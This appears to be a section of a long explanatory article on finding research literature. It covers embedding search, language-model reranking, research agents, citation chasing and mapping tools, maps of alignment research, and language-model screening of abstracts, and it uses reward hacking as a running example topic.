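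*MUSES* (2026) reports similar figures for a harder task, predicting which new works a researcher will cite using only their publication history. Over 134,314 cases, one SPECTER2 method recovered 9% of those works in its top 100 results and 21% in its top 1,000. It found at least one of them in the top 100 in 32% of cases. *MUSES* concludes that retrieval finds "entry points, not complete reading lists". Someone new to reward hacking can start from the first page of results, but will probably miss much of the literature if they stop there.

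### Reranking by a language model

Many tools gather candidates with a search that takes little compute, then have a language model read the abstracts and reorder them. The model can follow instructions that a vector comparison can't, such as "include tampering with the reward mechanism, but leave out the design of reward functions". But it can't recover a paper that the first search missed or ranked too low to pass on.

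Agarwal and colleagues tried two ways of reranking. In the first, GPT-4 received the whole list and had to return it in order of relevance, but about 40% of the time it returned an incomplete list. In the second, called debate ranking, the model wrote arguments for and against each candidate, quoted sentences from the abstract in support, and gave a probability that the paper belonged. A program checked that the quoted sentences were in the abstract and prompted the model again if they weren't. Debate ranking did better than the first method but worse than plain ranking by SPECTER2. Removing the check made debate ranking slightly but measurably worse.

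Embeddings kept this lead in a newer test. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (Sahu, Charlin and Pal, 2026) ranked the same pool of candidates in several ways. The embedding model Qwen3 placed 22.2% of the papers that were actually cited in the top 100, compared with 12.2% for debate ranking. Debate ranking scored higher, 79.7 against 65.3, on a measure of how many different topics the top of the list covers without repetition. For reward hacking, where different groups use different terms, the more varied list may be worth the lower hit rate.

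### The loop of a research agent

A research agent repeats these steps and uses what it reads to choose its next search. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes an automated research system that works this way. A planning agent writes six to ten queries covering the central topic, the main methods, rival approaches and benchmarks. A script runs the queries and saves a file that lists, for every paper, the query that found it, its web address and the time. The writing agent may cite only papers in that file. After the first draft, another agent looks for passages with too few citations, a planner turns those gaps into a few more queries, and the writing agent revises the passages.

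Unlike a single search, this loop can solve the synonym problem. An agent that starts with "reward hacking" may read an abstract that also mentions specification gaming and search for that term next. But an agent that looks for gaps in a draft will find them only in topics the draft already mentions. If nothing in the first round mentions reward tampering, the draft will have no thinly cited passage about it to prompt another search.

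The evidence on how much the extra rounds of searching add is mixed. In *ScholarQuest* (2026), a benchmark of 1,111 queries, agents beat single-pass search on every reported measure of precision and F1. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tested the less clear-cut task of finding papers that could inspire a new piece of research. About two-thirds of the right papers that an agent saw came from its first search, which used the query as written. Follow-up searches added few, and sometimes narrowed to a subtopic and missed the rest.

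*ScholarCatalyst* also found that, when making their final rankings, agents discarded about half of the right papers that the search engine had placed in its top 100. In one case, the engine ranked two of the right papers first and fifth, and both agents retrieved them, but one agent kept only one of the papers and the other kept neither.

*MagTrace* (2026) measured how much a single search improves a model's answers and how much more an agent that searches repeatedly adds. It scored answers about 18 magnetic materials against published papers. A model answering from memory scored 0.548, the same model with a single search over abstracts scored 0.676, and the full agent scored 0.839. The agent could also read open-access papers in full, so repeated searching may account for only part of its gain over the single search.

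### How much current tools find

*Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026), a presentation at the US National Academies, summarised 18 studies that compared 22 AI search tools with search strategies written by people. Median precision was 7%. Median recall was 17%, but recall ranged from 0% to 97%, so the median is a poor guide to any particular tool's recall. The slides don't name the models behind the tools. Adam last searched for studies in October 2025, so none of the results can come from models released since then.

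In February and March 2025, Lau and Golder (2025) tested the literature assistant Elicit on the questions from four finished health reviews, in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*. They describe Elicit as running on GPT-3, already an old model at the time. Elicit found on average 39.5% of the eligible studies, compared with 94.5% for the original searches. The comparison favours the original searches because the list of eligible studies consists of the studies those searches found, plus 11 that only Elicit found.

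Elicit's precision of 41.8% isn't directly comparable with the original searches' 7.55%, because Elicit's figure counts only the papers it kept after its own screening, while the other counts everything the searches returned. For each of the four reviews, Elicit first selected the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant. These 2,000 papers included 115 of the 206 eligible studies, so Elicit's search alone had a recall of 56% and a precision of about 6%. Elicit then screened out 34 of those 115 eligible studies.

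The search therefore missed 91 eligible studies, far more than the screening did. Semantic Scholar, the index that Elicit uses, contained 76 of them, so Elicit could have found them but ranked them too low. Elicit has since raised the limit. *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, a review, used Elicit in July 2026 to rank 5,000 records for one question. A longer list should find some of the missed studies, though the review gives no recall figure.

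General-purpose chatbots with web search have done no better. *PaperAsk* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash through their ordinary web interfaces. On 100 requests for arXiv papers on a given topic, the models missed over 60% of the relevant papers, even though everything on arXiv is free to read.

Of these tests, *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to alignment in subject. It gave seven research agents the topics of 72 well-known surveys on language models and checked which of the surveys' papers the agents found. OpenAI's o3 did best with 20.9%, or about 11 of the 53 papers in an average survey. The other six found between 3% and 15%. In 119 of 504 runs, the agent retrieved the survey whose papers it was supposed to find. In a re-test, three newer agents found at most 25.1%, and the improvement came mainly from listing more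 papers.

In July and August 2026, Al Kalbani and colleagues asked five tools for every article that mentions the Spanish plume, and checked the answers against 102 articles that an earlier review had collected by hand. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 42 of them as a coding agent and 40 in ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which runs many searches before writing a report. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16. Claude Opus 5 found 15 as a coding agent and 7 in its web interface. Together, the five tools found 57 of the 102.

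Much of the shortfall came from restricted access. When the team logged in to a university library, OpenAI's coding agent went from finding 42 articles to 82, and Claude's from 15 to 79. Paywalls matter less in alignment, where most papers are free, but free sites can still block software. The American Meteorological Society's website blocked Claude's automated requests, so without the login Claude found none of the 11 articles there, while OpenAI's agent found 8.

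The task was also harder than most, because 84 of the 102 articles mention the Spanish plume only in passing. The tools did better on the 18 that discuss it at any length, but still found only 4 to 12 of them.

*Idea2Prior* (2026) is more relevant to novelty checks. It gave each system a description of an idea from a known paper and let it name up to five matching works. The comparison included the Deep Research modes of ChatGPT and Gemini as of October 2026. The paper reports success rates of 53%, 43% and 37%, each over 30 descriptions. At those rates, a researcher checking an idea that already exists in one published paper would fail to find that paper about half the time.

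### Human reference lists as an answer key

Many of these figures measure agreement with a list of papers that somebody chose. Two 2026 papers used such lists and reported results that seem to contradict each other.

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) compared literature searches by experts and AI tools for eight planned research projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc working on the topic searched the literature in the usual way and chose up to 50 of the most important papers. Other students gave a short description of the project to three mid-2025 tools: ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Papers chosen by both the expert and a tool made up 2% to 5% of their combined lists.

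This overlap is a share of all the papers that either side listed, so it differs from recall, the share of the experts' 194 papers that the tools found. Recall was between 6% and 9%. That range understates what the tools found, because a match required the same title and the same category (review, highly cited, recent or other). A paper that an expert filed under "recent" and the tool filed under "highly cited" counted as a miss.

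The experts also judged the papers that only the tools had listed. They considered 119 of Deep Research's 139 additional papers relevant. If those papers also count as part of the literature, the experts had found 62% of it and Deep Research 44%. These figures are rough because a paper listed in two categories counts twice. They suggest that the overlap was small mostly because the literature was much larger than either list.

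Using a newer model made little difference. In July 2026 the team repeated one project with ChatGPT Pro 5.5, which listed 44 papers, including 4 of the 14 the expert had chosen. GPT-4o had also found 4 of the 14. The expert had included older work on field theory from outside cosmology, and neither model searched that far beyond the wording of the project description.

Sahu and colleagues used the reference lists of 250 computer-science papers posted to arXiv in June 2025. Their program reads a paper with its citations removed, writes search queries, and runs them on arXiv, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. It then collects the references of the papers it finds, and the references of those papers, up to three steps away. Finally it ranks everything by relevance. Recall depends heavily on how far down the ranking one reads:

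| Papers examined | Database search alone, unranked | With bibliographies, ranked by embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 22.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 51.9% |
| 10,000 | under 15% | over 80% |

The upper rows overstate what the bibliographies contribute, because the plain search also lacks ranking. Their contribution is clear in the last row, where the plain search reaches at most about 15% even with 100,000 papers.

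The results contradict each other much less when the lists are of similar length. Hell and colleagues allowed each tool 50 papers per project, and recall was 6% to 9%. Sahu and colleagues' best method reached 10% recall with 20 papers and 22% with 100. It needed about 10,000 candidates to exceed 80%. Papers in the set had 37 references on average, so only about 30 of those candidates would be correct. Such a list is useful if a model screens it next, but impractical for a person to use directly.

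The two studies also started from different inputs. The physicists had only a few sentences about work that nobody had done yet, as someone planning an experiment usually does. Their results show what such a person would get from a chatbot, although the comparison can't separate a tool's failures from an expert's preferences. Sahu and colleagues started from finished papers, whose full text reveals much more about what the authors had read. Their test shows how many of the cited papers a search can reach. It also favors programs that follow other people's reference lists, because such programs tend to find whatever people in that field habitually cite.

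Sahu and colleagues also argue that human reference lists are not a sound answer key. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, rate how relevant each cited paper was to the paper citing it. It rated 51% of the human references as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% of the papers in lists of the same length from the best automatic rankings. Work by the citing authors or their co-authors made up 5.1% of the human references, about 2.5 times its share in the automatic lists.

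The first comparison partly reflects how the rating worked. The model had only each cited paper's title and abstract, which don't show why the paper was cited. It gave PyTorch, a software library, a low score as a reference in a paper on language-model safety, although it is normal to cite the software one has used. An embedding ranking picks papers whose abstracts resemble the query paper, so a model that rates papers by their abstracts will naturally score them highly. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked the ratings against human ones.

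The finding about collaborators doesn't explain the gap either. References to the authors' own circle were, if anything, slightly more relevant, averaging 56 out of 100 compared with about 51 for the rest. There were also too few of them to change the overall average much.

Still, the basic objection to scoring search tools against reference lists is right. A reference list mixes work on the paper's subject with software, standard methods and papers cited out of habit, so a tool that finds every paper on reward hacking and nothing else would score poorly. Reference lists also omit relevant work. An academic paper on reward hacking may well cite none of the forum posts on specification gaming, and a tool scored against its references would get no credit for finding them.

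But flawed reference lists can't account for most of what the tools miss, because the tools also miss many papers in tests that don't rely on citations. Lau and Golder tested Elicit on studies that met written inclusion rules, and it found 40% of them. Al Kalbani and colleagues tested agents on articles containing an exact phrase, and the best agent without library access found 41%.

### Asking the same question twice

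Research agents often return different papers when somebody repeats a question. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

For two lists of equal length, an index of 25% means that they share 40% of their entries.

In *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision*, Dathe, Hoffmann and Mangold (2026) asked several tools the same psychology question twice between November 2025 and January 2026. The overlap index between each tool's two source lists was 28% for Consensus, 25% for ChatGPT (GPT-5 in Deep Research mode), 18% for You.com and 12% for Perplexity. These figures are only rough indications because they come from one question and two runs.

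In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) found even less agreement. They gave Google's April 2026 research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times on one day. A typical report cited 79 web addresses, and the median index between two reports was just over 1%, which means they shared one or two addresses. The reports agreed more on content, with an index of 12% for the organisations, products and other names they mentioned. Agreement should be higher in a search for papers, because this prompt was broad and drew on the open web, and the study counted two addresses for the same document as different.

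Measured agreement between answers depends heavily on what is counted. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) compared the websites cited, not the individual pages, and found an index of about 30% for Gemini, 40% for SearchGPT and 50% for Perplexity. Two answers that both cite arXiv would agree on this measure even if they cited different papers.

Results look steadier when the collection is fixed. *ScholarQuest* ran each agent three times on an unchanging index, and each agent's recall was nearly the same across runs. But that recall is an average over 1,111 queries, and an agent could find the same number of papers each time without finding the same ones.

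Traditional searches do not repeat perfectly either. For *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, two information specialists reran 43 database searches from ten health reviews. One specialist's number of records differed from the original by more than 10% in 58% of the searches, and the other's did in 49%. The specialists had written search strategies to start from, but the exported reports that Dathe and colleagues examined didn't include the databases, keywords or date of the search, so nobody could work out why two runs had differed.

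Anyone who uses an agent for a review can reduce the problem by saving its queries and everything it retrieves, as *The Agentic Scientist* does. Pooling several searches also helps. In Al Kalbani and colleagues' study, five tools together found 57 articles, 15 more than the best tool found alone. If one run finds no precedent for an idea about reward hacking, that is weak evidence that the idea is new, because the next run may well retrieve different papers.

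### Which papers a search favours

Several factors can bias search tools towards well-known papers. Some engines use citation counts when ranking results. Famous titles also appear more often in language models' training data. A program that follows references can reach a heavily cited paper through many others, but it cannot reach an uncited paper this way.

The physics study offers some evidence for this bias. Together, its three tools matched 15% of the papers that the experts had listed as highly cited, but only 6% of those listed as recent. Much of the difference comes from ChatGPT Deep Research, which matched 12 of 51 highly cited papers and 6 of 102 recent ones, while Gemini showed hardly any difference. The requirement to match categories may also explain part of the gap, since an expert and a model probably agree more easily on which papers are famous.

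The five tools were biased towards newer weather articles, together finding 78% of those published since 2020 but 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. Access explains most of this bias for OpenAI's coding agent, which found about the same share of old and new articles once it had the library login. Claude's agent still found 39% of the articles from before 2000, compared with 93% of those from 2020 onwards. An age bias would matter less in alignment because the field is young, but searches could easily miss early discussions of reward hacking.

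Tools that learn from a user's own history have a related bias towards the familiar. In *MUSES*, the top 100 suggestions included at least one paper the researcher went on to cite 37% of the time. The figure fell to 32% for works the researcher had never cited before, and to 29% for works that recent co-authors hadn't cited either. An alignment researcher who has always published on "reward hacking" would probably get good suggestions from researchers who use that term and poorer ones from those who write about "specification gaming".

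A bias towards famous papers matters most when checking whether an idea is new. If a search for reward hacking stops after 50 results, the papers it misses will tend to be little-known, and an overlooked precedent is likely to be among them.

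## Following citations and mapping similar papers

A search for "reward hacking" can miss a paper on specification gaming, but citations may still connect the two topics. Authors tend to cite related research even when it uses different terms, so a reader with a few relevant papers can find more by following citations. Mapping tools automate this and draw the results as a network. Other maps don't use citations and instead place papers by how similar their texts are.

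### How citations measure similarity

A reader can follow a paper's references (backward chasing) with only the paper itself, but needs a citation index to find later papers that cite it (forward chasing).

Two papers that never cite each other can still be linked indirectly, through co-citation if a later paper cites both, or through bibliographic coupling if both cite the same earlier work. Coupling works as soon as a paper is published because its reference list is already complete, while co-citations build up only as later papers cite it.

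Simply counting shared references favours papers with long reference lists, so a common score divides the count by the geometric mean of the two lists' lengths:

coupling(*A*, *B*) = shared references / √(references in *A* × references in *B*).

If one paper has 20 references, another has 45, and they share 12, the score is 12 / √(20 × 45) = 12 / 30 = 0.4. If the second paper were a survey with 500 references, the same 12 would give only 12 / 100 = 0.12. The score is the same cosine used in embedding search, applied to vectors that have a 1 for every work a paper cites and a 0 for every other work.

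A forum post without indexed references scores zero against every other document, even if it links to thirty papers, because the score uses only links that the index has recorded. (Strictly, the formula gives 0/0, which a program has to treat as zero.) Co-citation can still connect the post to other papers if papers cite it and the index has an entry for it.

A citation index can miss a link between two papers even when it includes both. Tay explains in *All about citation chasing and tools that does citation chasing* that an index has to match each reference to a record, and that a misspelt name or an unusual citation style can make the match fail. Tay also summarises Michael Gusenbauer's comparison of 59 databases, based on 259 mostly well-cited papers. For the median paper, Semantic Scholar listed 27% fewer citations than whichever database listed the most, and OpenAlex listed 31% fewer.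 Google Scholar usually had the highest count, but it may match references too loosely, so the true shortfall is probably smaller.

### What the mapping tools use

Connected Papers, ResearchRabbit and Litmaps all start from papers the user supplies, but they look for different links. *Elicit*, a review of that literature assistant, describes Connected Papers as combining co-citation with bibliographic coupling. ResearchRabbit's "Similar" search looks for papers often cited alongside the starting papers, according to ResearchRabbit's *Citation networks*. Litmaps follows direct citations and shared references, and Tay notes that it can also compare titles and abstracts. The limits on starting papers below come from a comparison in *ResearchRabbit*, a review of that tool, and the data sources come from Tay. Both date from 2023 or 2024, so details may have changed.

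| Tool | Links it uses | Starting papers | Citation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected Papers | Co-citation, bibliographic coupling | One | Semantic Scholar |
| ResearchRabbit | Co-citation, shared authors | Any number | Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex |
| Litmaps | Direct citations, shared references, text similarity, shared authors | One or up to 20 in the free version, depending on the map | Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Crossref |

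The choice of tool affects which papers someone researching reward hacking will find. Co-citation favours established papers that many others cite together. A preprint from last week is more likely to appear through shared references or text similarity.

### How much citation chasing finds

Nobody seems to have published the recall of any of these three tools. *Deep learning methods in metagenomics*, a review in biology, shows how many papers one of them can add. The review team ran Connected Papers on 144 articles and got 2,443 new suggestions. They kept the 130 with the most links to the collection, then applied their original keyword query to the titles and abstracts, which left 23. The keyword filter removes any paper that describes the subject in other words, and finding such papers is the main reason to follow citations.

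The evidence on the underlying methods is better. Sjögårde and Ahlgren (2024), in *Seed-based information retrieval in networks of research publications*, compared the kinds of link on 3,000 medical systematic reviews. They picked five references at random from each review and tested how well each kind of link recovered the rest. Co-citation did better than bibliographic coupling or direct citation, combining all three did better still, and adding text similarity helped further. They counted each review's recent references as correct answers, including background reading, so the test has the weaknesses of any test against a reference list.

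Janssens, Gwinn and colleagues (2020), in *Novel citation-based search method for scientific literature*, tested the CoCites search tool on 250 medical reviews. For each review, they started from its two most-cited included studies, collected papers cited alongside them, and then followed direct citations from the relevant ones. Median recall was 75%, but this counts the two starting papers as finds, which matters because the median review included only 14 studies. CoCites found 63% of the 4,261 other studies across all the reviews.

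Recall depended heavily on the starting papers. Median recall was 34% in the 19 reviews whose two starting papers were rarely cited together, and 83% in the 96 reviews where at least half of the papers citing the less-cited starting paper also cited the other. Median recall was also low, at 37.5%, when fewer than 20 papers cited the starting papers, but only seven reviews were in that group.

A newcomer may not know any studies that belong in the review to start from. Rajit, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Automated citation searching in systematic review production*, tested citation searching without that advantage. For 27 reviews in health, environmental management and social policy, they started from papers cited in the background and methods sections, leaving out any that the review had included as evidence. Following citations one step backward and forward gave a median recall of 36% and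 a precision of 2.6%. Recall exceeded 80% in only three reviews. Even these figures are generous, because for each review the team reported the combination of starting papers that worked best.

Following citations for two steps finds far more relevant papers but leaves thousands of records to screen. *BibliZap* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that follows the citations of the starting papers and then the citations of everything it has found. On 66 medical reviews, the tool reached an average recall of 75% when it started from one included study and 90% when it started from three. The user would have had to screen a median of about 6,100 records in the first case and 7,200 in the second, and only about 0.5% of them were relevant.

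*BibliZap* was more practical as a supplement to a PubMed search, which alone found 75% of the included studies. Adding the tool's 500 highest-ranked papers raised this to 91%, and screening its full output, up to 10,000 papers per review, raised it to 97%. At least for medicine, these figures support the earlier assumption that citation chasing can recover half of the papers lost before screening. In computer science, Sahu and colleagues also found that following bibliographies raised recall considerably.

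Reviewers seldom start with three papers they know will make the final list. *From Little Things Big Things Grow* (2022) collected the starting papers that medical reviewers had used, and on average only 36% of them were included in the final review. At that rate, a reviewer would need about eight starting papers to have three that are included. Following citations from the collected papers raised recall but sharply reduced precision.

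The number of new papers that citation chasing adds also depends on how thorough the first search was. Wright, Golder and Rodriguez-Lopez (2014), in *Citation searching*, looked up every paper citing the 40 studies in one health review. Bentegeac and colleagues report that this found only one more study to include. By contrast, *Guidelines for the Search Strategy to Update Systematic Literature Reviews* (2020) describes a software engineering case in which forward chasing replaced the database search. Starting from an old review and the studies in it, the team found about as many new papers as a separate update of that review had included.

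*Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined over 2,200 reviews in health, social policy and environmental research and found that only 195 reported using any tool to search citations. Most of those used a standard database or Google Scholar.

These results should carry over fairly well to alignment papers on arXiv and at conferences, which have ordinary reference lists, but they are much too optimistic for forum posts. CoCites found 69% of the studies that its citation database had fully indexed, but only 33% of those that appeared in the database only as entries in other papers' reference lists. Forum posts usually appear in citation databases only as such entries, if at all.

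### A map of alignment research from 2022

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, mapped the alignment literature by its text, so forum posts could appear beside papers. They gathered much more than they mapped:

| Source | Items |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Blog and personal website articles | 1,326 |
| arXiv papers on alignment | 707 |
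| Wiki entries | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Newsletter summaries | 420 |
| Reports and papers outside arXiv | 372 |
| Books | 23 |

For comparison they also collected some 28,000 LessWrong posts, 1,679 AI papers that the alignment papers cited, and 1,000 papers on quantum physics.

The map covers only the Alignment Forum and arXiv. The team ran each title and abstract through SPECTER, the predecessor of SPECTER2, which turned the text into a list of 768 numbers. Many forum posts have no abstract, so the team used the first two to five paragraphs instead. SPECTER's developers trained it using citations, so even this text map partly reflects who tends to cite whom. A method called UMAP then reduced the 768 numbers to two, so that each item could be plotted as a point on a flat map. UMAP is designed to keep each point close to its neighbours in the original space.

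To find subfields, the team used an algorithm called k-means on the full embeddings. The user chooses a number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm places *k* centres among the points. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. This looks for the grouping that minimises

Σⱼ Σ_{*x* in cluster *j*} ‖*x* − *μ*ⱼ‖²,

the total squared distance between the points *x* and the centres *μ*ⱼ of their clusters. The team chose *k* = 5 and named the clusters after looking at who wrote the most in each one, checking the names against common words:

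| Cluster | Items | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Concepts and formal theory |
| Value alignment | 670 | Understanding human preferences and keeping AI from acting against them |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models |
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment, often trained by reinforcement learning |
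| AI governance | 383 | Politics, economics, ethics and military questions |

The clusters add up to 3,201 items, although the two sources had 2,845 between them, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The cluster names are plausible, and the map reflects a real difference in where people publish, with most of the theoretical work on the Alignment Forum and most of the applied work on arXiv. But k-means always returns *k* clusters, whether or not the field has them. With *k* set to five, it would divide even points scattered evenly over a square into five regions, and those regions could probably be given plausible names too. The total distance can't determine the right number of clusters either, because the best possible total keeps falling as *k* rises. Researchers usually look for the point where the improvement slows down, which is a matter of judgement. Kirchner and colleagues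 acknowledge that their choice was partly subjective, and that papers in one cluster need not share a method or a research agenda.

### The fall in arXiv papers that never happened

When the team plotted publications by year, alignment papers on arXiv appeared to drop sharply after 2019, while forum posts kept increasing. The drop appeared because the arXiv list started from a bibliography compiled in 2020, and the team added later papers by hand and missed many. Without the forum curve for comparison, the drop could easily have been mistaken for a real trend in the field.

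To fill the gap, the team trained a classifier to score how likely each paper was to be alignment research. It used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, on the SPECTER embeddings. The positive examples were the 707 arXiv alignment papers, and the negative examples were the 1,679 papers they cited that were not on the list. After training on 80% of the papers, the classifier had an AUC of 0.75 on the rest.

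AUC, or "area under the curve", is the area under a plot of recall against the share of negatives wrongly accepted as the cutoff moves from strict to lenient. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. The test set had about 141 alignment papers and 336 cited papers, which make roughly 47,000 pairs. At an AUC of 0.75, the classifier puts one pair in four in the wrong order, or nearly 12,000 pairs.

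An AUC doesn't show how many papers the classifier would miss or wrongly accept at any particular cutoff. The team compared the scores of forum posts and inspected some papers, then set the cutoff at 75% and applied the classifier to everything in arXiv's AI category. It selected 4,621 papers, over six times as many as the original list contained. With these added, the number of arXiv papers grew about as fast as the number of forum posts.

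That growth is believable, but 4,621 is not a reliable count. If the category held 50,000 papers at the time, nearly all of them irrelevant, a classifier that wrongly accepted 5% of the irrelevant ones would add about 2,500 papers, more than half of the total. The paper gives no precision for the selected papers, so readers can't tell how many of them were relevant.

The negative examples also had problems. Alignment papers cite other alignment papers, and any that the hand-made list had missed were labelled as negatives, so the classifier learned to reject them. This mislabelling could make the measured AUC too low, because the test would count correct answers on those papers as mistakes. Papers that alignment researchers cite aren't typical of the AI category either, which includes work on subjects such as scheduling and knowledge databases. The classifier may do better or worse on those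 subjects. It reliably rejected the quantum physics papers, but those are much easier to tell apart from alignment papers. Later classifiers use language models and written definitions instead.

The team also found that the clusters stayed in distinct regions of the map after the 4,621 new papers were added. This supports the map less strongly because the classifier had picked papers whose embeddings resembled those already in the collection.

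Kirchner and colleagues published the data and the collection code, and planned regular updates. Their collection became the Alignment Research Dataset, whose public copy later fell out of date. Anyone using an old copy would see another drop in papers at its last update, for the same reason as in 2022.

### CSET's citation clusters

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mapped AI safety by citations at about the same time. Its Map of Science groups papers from across the sciences into clusters whose members cite each other heavily. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked for clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. A robust system keeps working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. In reward learning, a model infers its goal from people instead of being given it.

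They first found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers used one of their keywords and at least half were about AI. They cut these to 13 by reading titles. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each and kept the eight clusters where at least 40% of papers seemed relevant. Starting from whole clusters let them include papers that used none of the keywords.

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Main subject |
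|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | Inputs designed to make a model fail |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | Explaining neural networks and extracting rules from them |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | Robots learning from people |

The samples suggest that a little over 80% of the 15,197 papers were relevant, though the estimates are rough. The estimate for one reward-learning cluster is 81% in the main text but 56% in the appendix. Toner and Acharya also doubted how well that area fits AI safety, since much of the work seemed intended to make robots more responsive to individual users.

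The count excludes relevant papers outside the eight clusters. The five interpretability clusters that Toner and Acharya shortlisted but discarded contained 2,775 papers, about 530 of them relevant by their estimates. More relevant papers were probably scattered through clusters they never shortlisted.

CSET's clusters and the 2022 text map by Kirchner and colleagues show nearly separate literatures. The largest group on the text map, alignment foundations, consisted mostly of forum posts, and the sources that CSET lists for its data don't include the Alignment Forum. CSET's largest safety cluster had 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail), which had no cluster of their own on the text map. CSET's closest match to the text map was an extra cluster that Toner and Acharya found incidentally. It had 1,268 papers on the future of AI, including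 Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and they judged 41% of it relevant. A newcomer who relied on only one map would get a very different idea of what the field works on depending on which one they used.

Citation clusters also change as new papers create new links. CSET updated its map in August 2021, before the analysis was published, and the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form. Toner and Acharya could only give the closest match for each.

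### Missing papers and misleading distances

Citation maps are most likely to miss recent papers, which are the ones a researcher most needs when checking whether an experiment on reward hacking is new. In the CoCites test, co-citation found only 1 of 365 studies that nobody had yet cited. Adding direct citations raised this to 176, because an uncited paper still has references of its own. Together, the two methods found 52% of studies up to a year old and 74% of those more than ten years old.

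Groups that don't cite each other are harder to notice, because the map around one group can look complete. Janssens and colleagues cite an analysis of 259 medical meta-analyses, each of which combined studies of the same question. Citations connected all the studies into one network in only 46% of the meta-analyses. The studies formed two separate networks in 39% and three or more in 15%. Following citations among those studies could not lead from one network to another, although a later paper that cites both would connect them.

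A similar split could separate academic papers on reward hacking from forum posts on specification gaming. A reader who knows that both groups exist can solve this by starting from at least one work in each. Text maps can also help, since two groups that never cite each other may still describe similar experiments.

Text maps have a different problem because a flat picture can't preserve all the distances between papers. In SPECTER's 768 dimensions, up to 769 points can be equally far from one another, but on a page at most three can. Any projection therefore has to push some papers together and pull others apart. UMAP gives priority to preserving neighbours, so the distance between two far-apart clusters in the picture is a poor guide to how different their subjects are.

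The map's layout also depends on UMAP's settings. Kirchner and colleagues used 250 neighbours for each point and found that the layout became unstable below 40. This distortion did not affect their clusters, because they ran k-means on the full embeddings, but a reader looking at the map sees only the two-dimensional projection. An empty area between two clusters may reflect a neglected research topic, an effect of the projection, or papers missing from the collection. Before treating it as a research opportunity, a reader should compare papers on either side using the original embeddings, then run a new search for work that would fall between them.

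## Screening titles and abstracts with language models

A thorough search for work on reward hacking, including citation chasing, can return several thousand papers, most of them irrelevant. A language model can read all their abstracts for a few dollars, but in published tests models kept between 15% and 100% of the relevant papers, depending on the review. The inclusion rules and the list of relevant papers used for scoring explain more of that variation than the choice of model does.

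### What the model receives and returns

A program sends the model one request per paper, containing instructions, the inclusion rules, and the paper's title and abstract. In *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews*, Oami, Okada and Nakada (2025) did this for five questions about treating sepsis. For one question, a paper had to report a randomised controlled trial comparing balanced crystalloids (a type of intravenous fluid) with 0.9% sodium chloride in adults with a known or suspected infection. The prompt also included a list of study designs to reject, such as case reports and animal experiments, and an instruction to answer only "include" or "exclude".

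Other programs prompt the model for more than a one-word answer. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (Godhwani and Benrimoh, 2025) describes a free tool that prompts the model to work through every rule in a fixed order, then give a decision and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A reviewer could use the score to rank the papers or pick out doubtful ones to read.

A model can also judge a paper against each rule separately and leave the final decision to a formula, such as "meets rules 1 and 2 and no exclusion rule". *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) tested this with eight recent models. Average recall fell from 41% to 38%, and precision also fell slightly. One wrong judgement can make such a formula reject a relevant paper. If a model judged each of eight rules correctly 95% of the time, with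 independent errors, only 66% of relevant papers would pass all eight.

Sometimes the model's answer contains no usable decision. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that treats such an answer as a rejection. Madeyski and colleagues instead recommend passing the paper being screened to a person and counting it as kept.

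### Trading recall against precision

The prompt alone can greatly change a model's screening results. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (Adam, Abosabie and colleagues, 2026) tested 515 prompts with three open models on four medical reviews. Averaged over models and reviews, recall ranged from 36% to 99% depending on the prompt, and specificity from 5% to 69%. Including the review's selection criteria raised the F1 score by about eight points, but shorter prompts with less information gave higher recall, probably because a model without the criteria has little basis for rejecting papers.

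Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*, tested 22 models on a review of methods for automating literature reviews. They used the F2 score, a variant of F1 that counts a missed paper four times as heavily as a wrongly kept one:

F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP).

Asking the model whether the abstract met the inclusion criteria raised F2 by 17% compared with a generic question. Also asking it to reason about the exclusion criteria increased the gain to 28.8%. Adding examples of past decisions to the prompt did not help on average.

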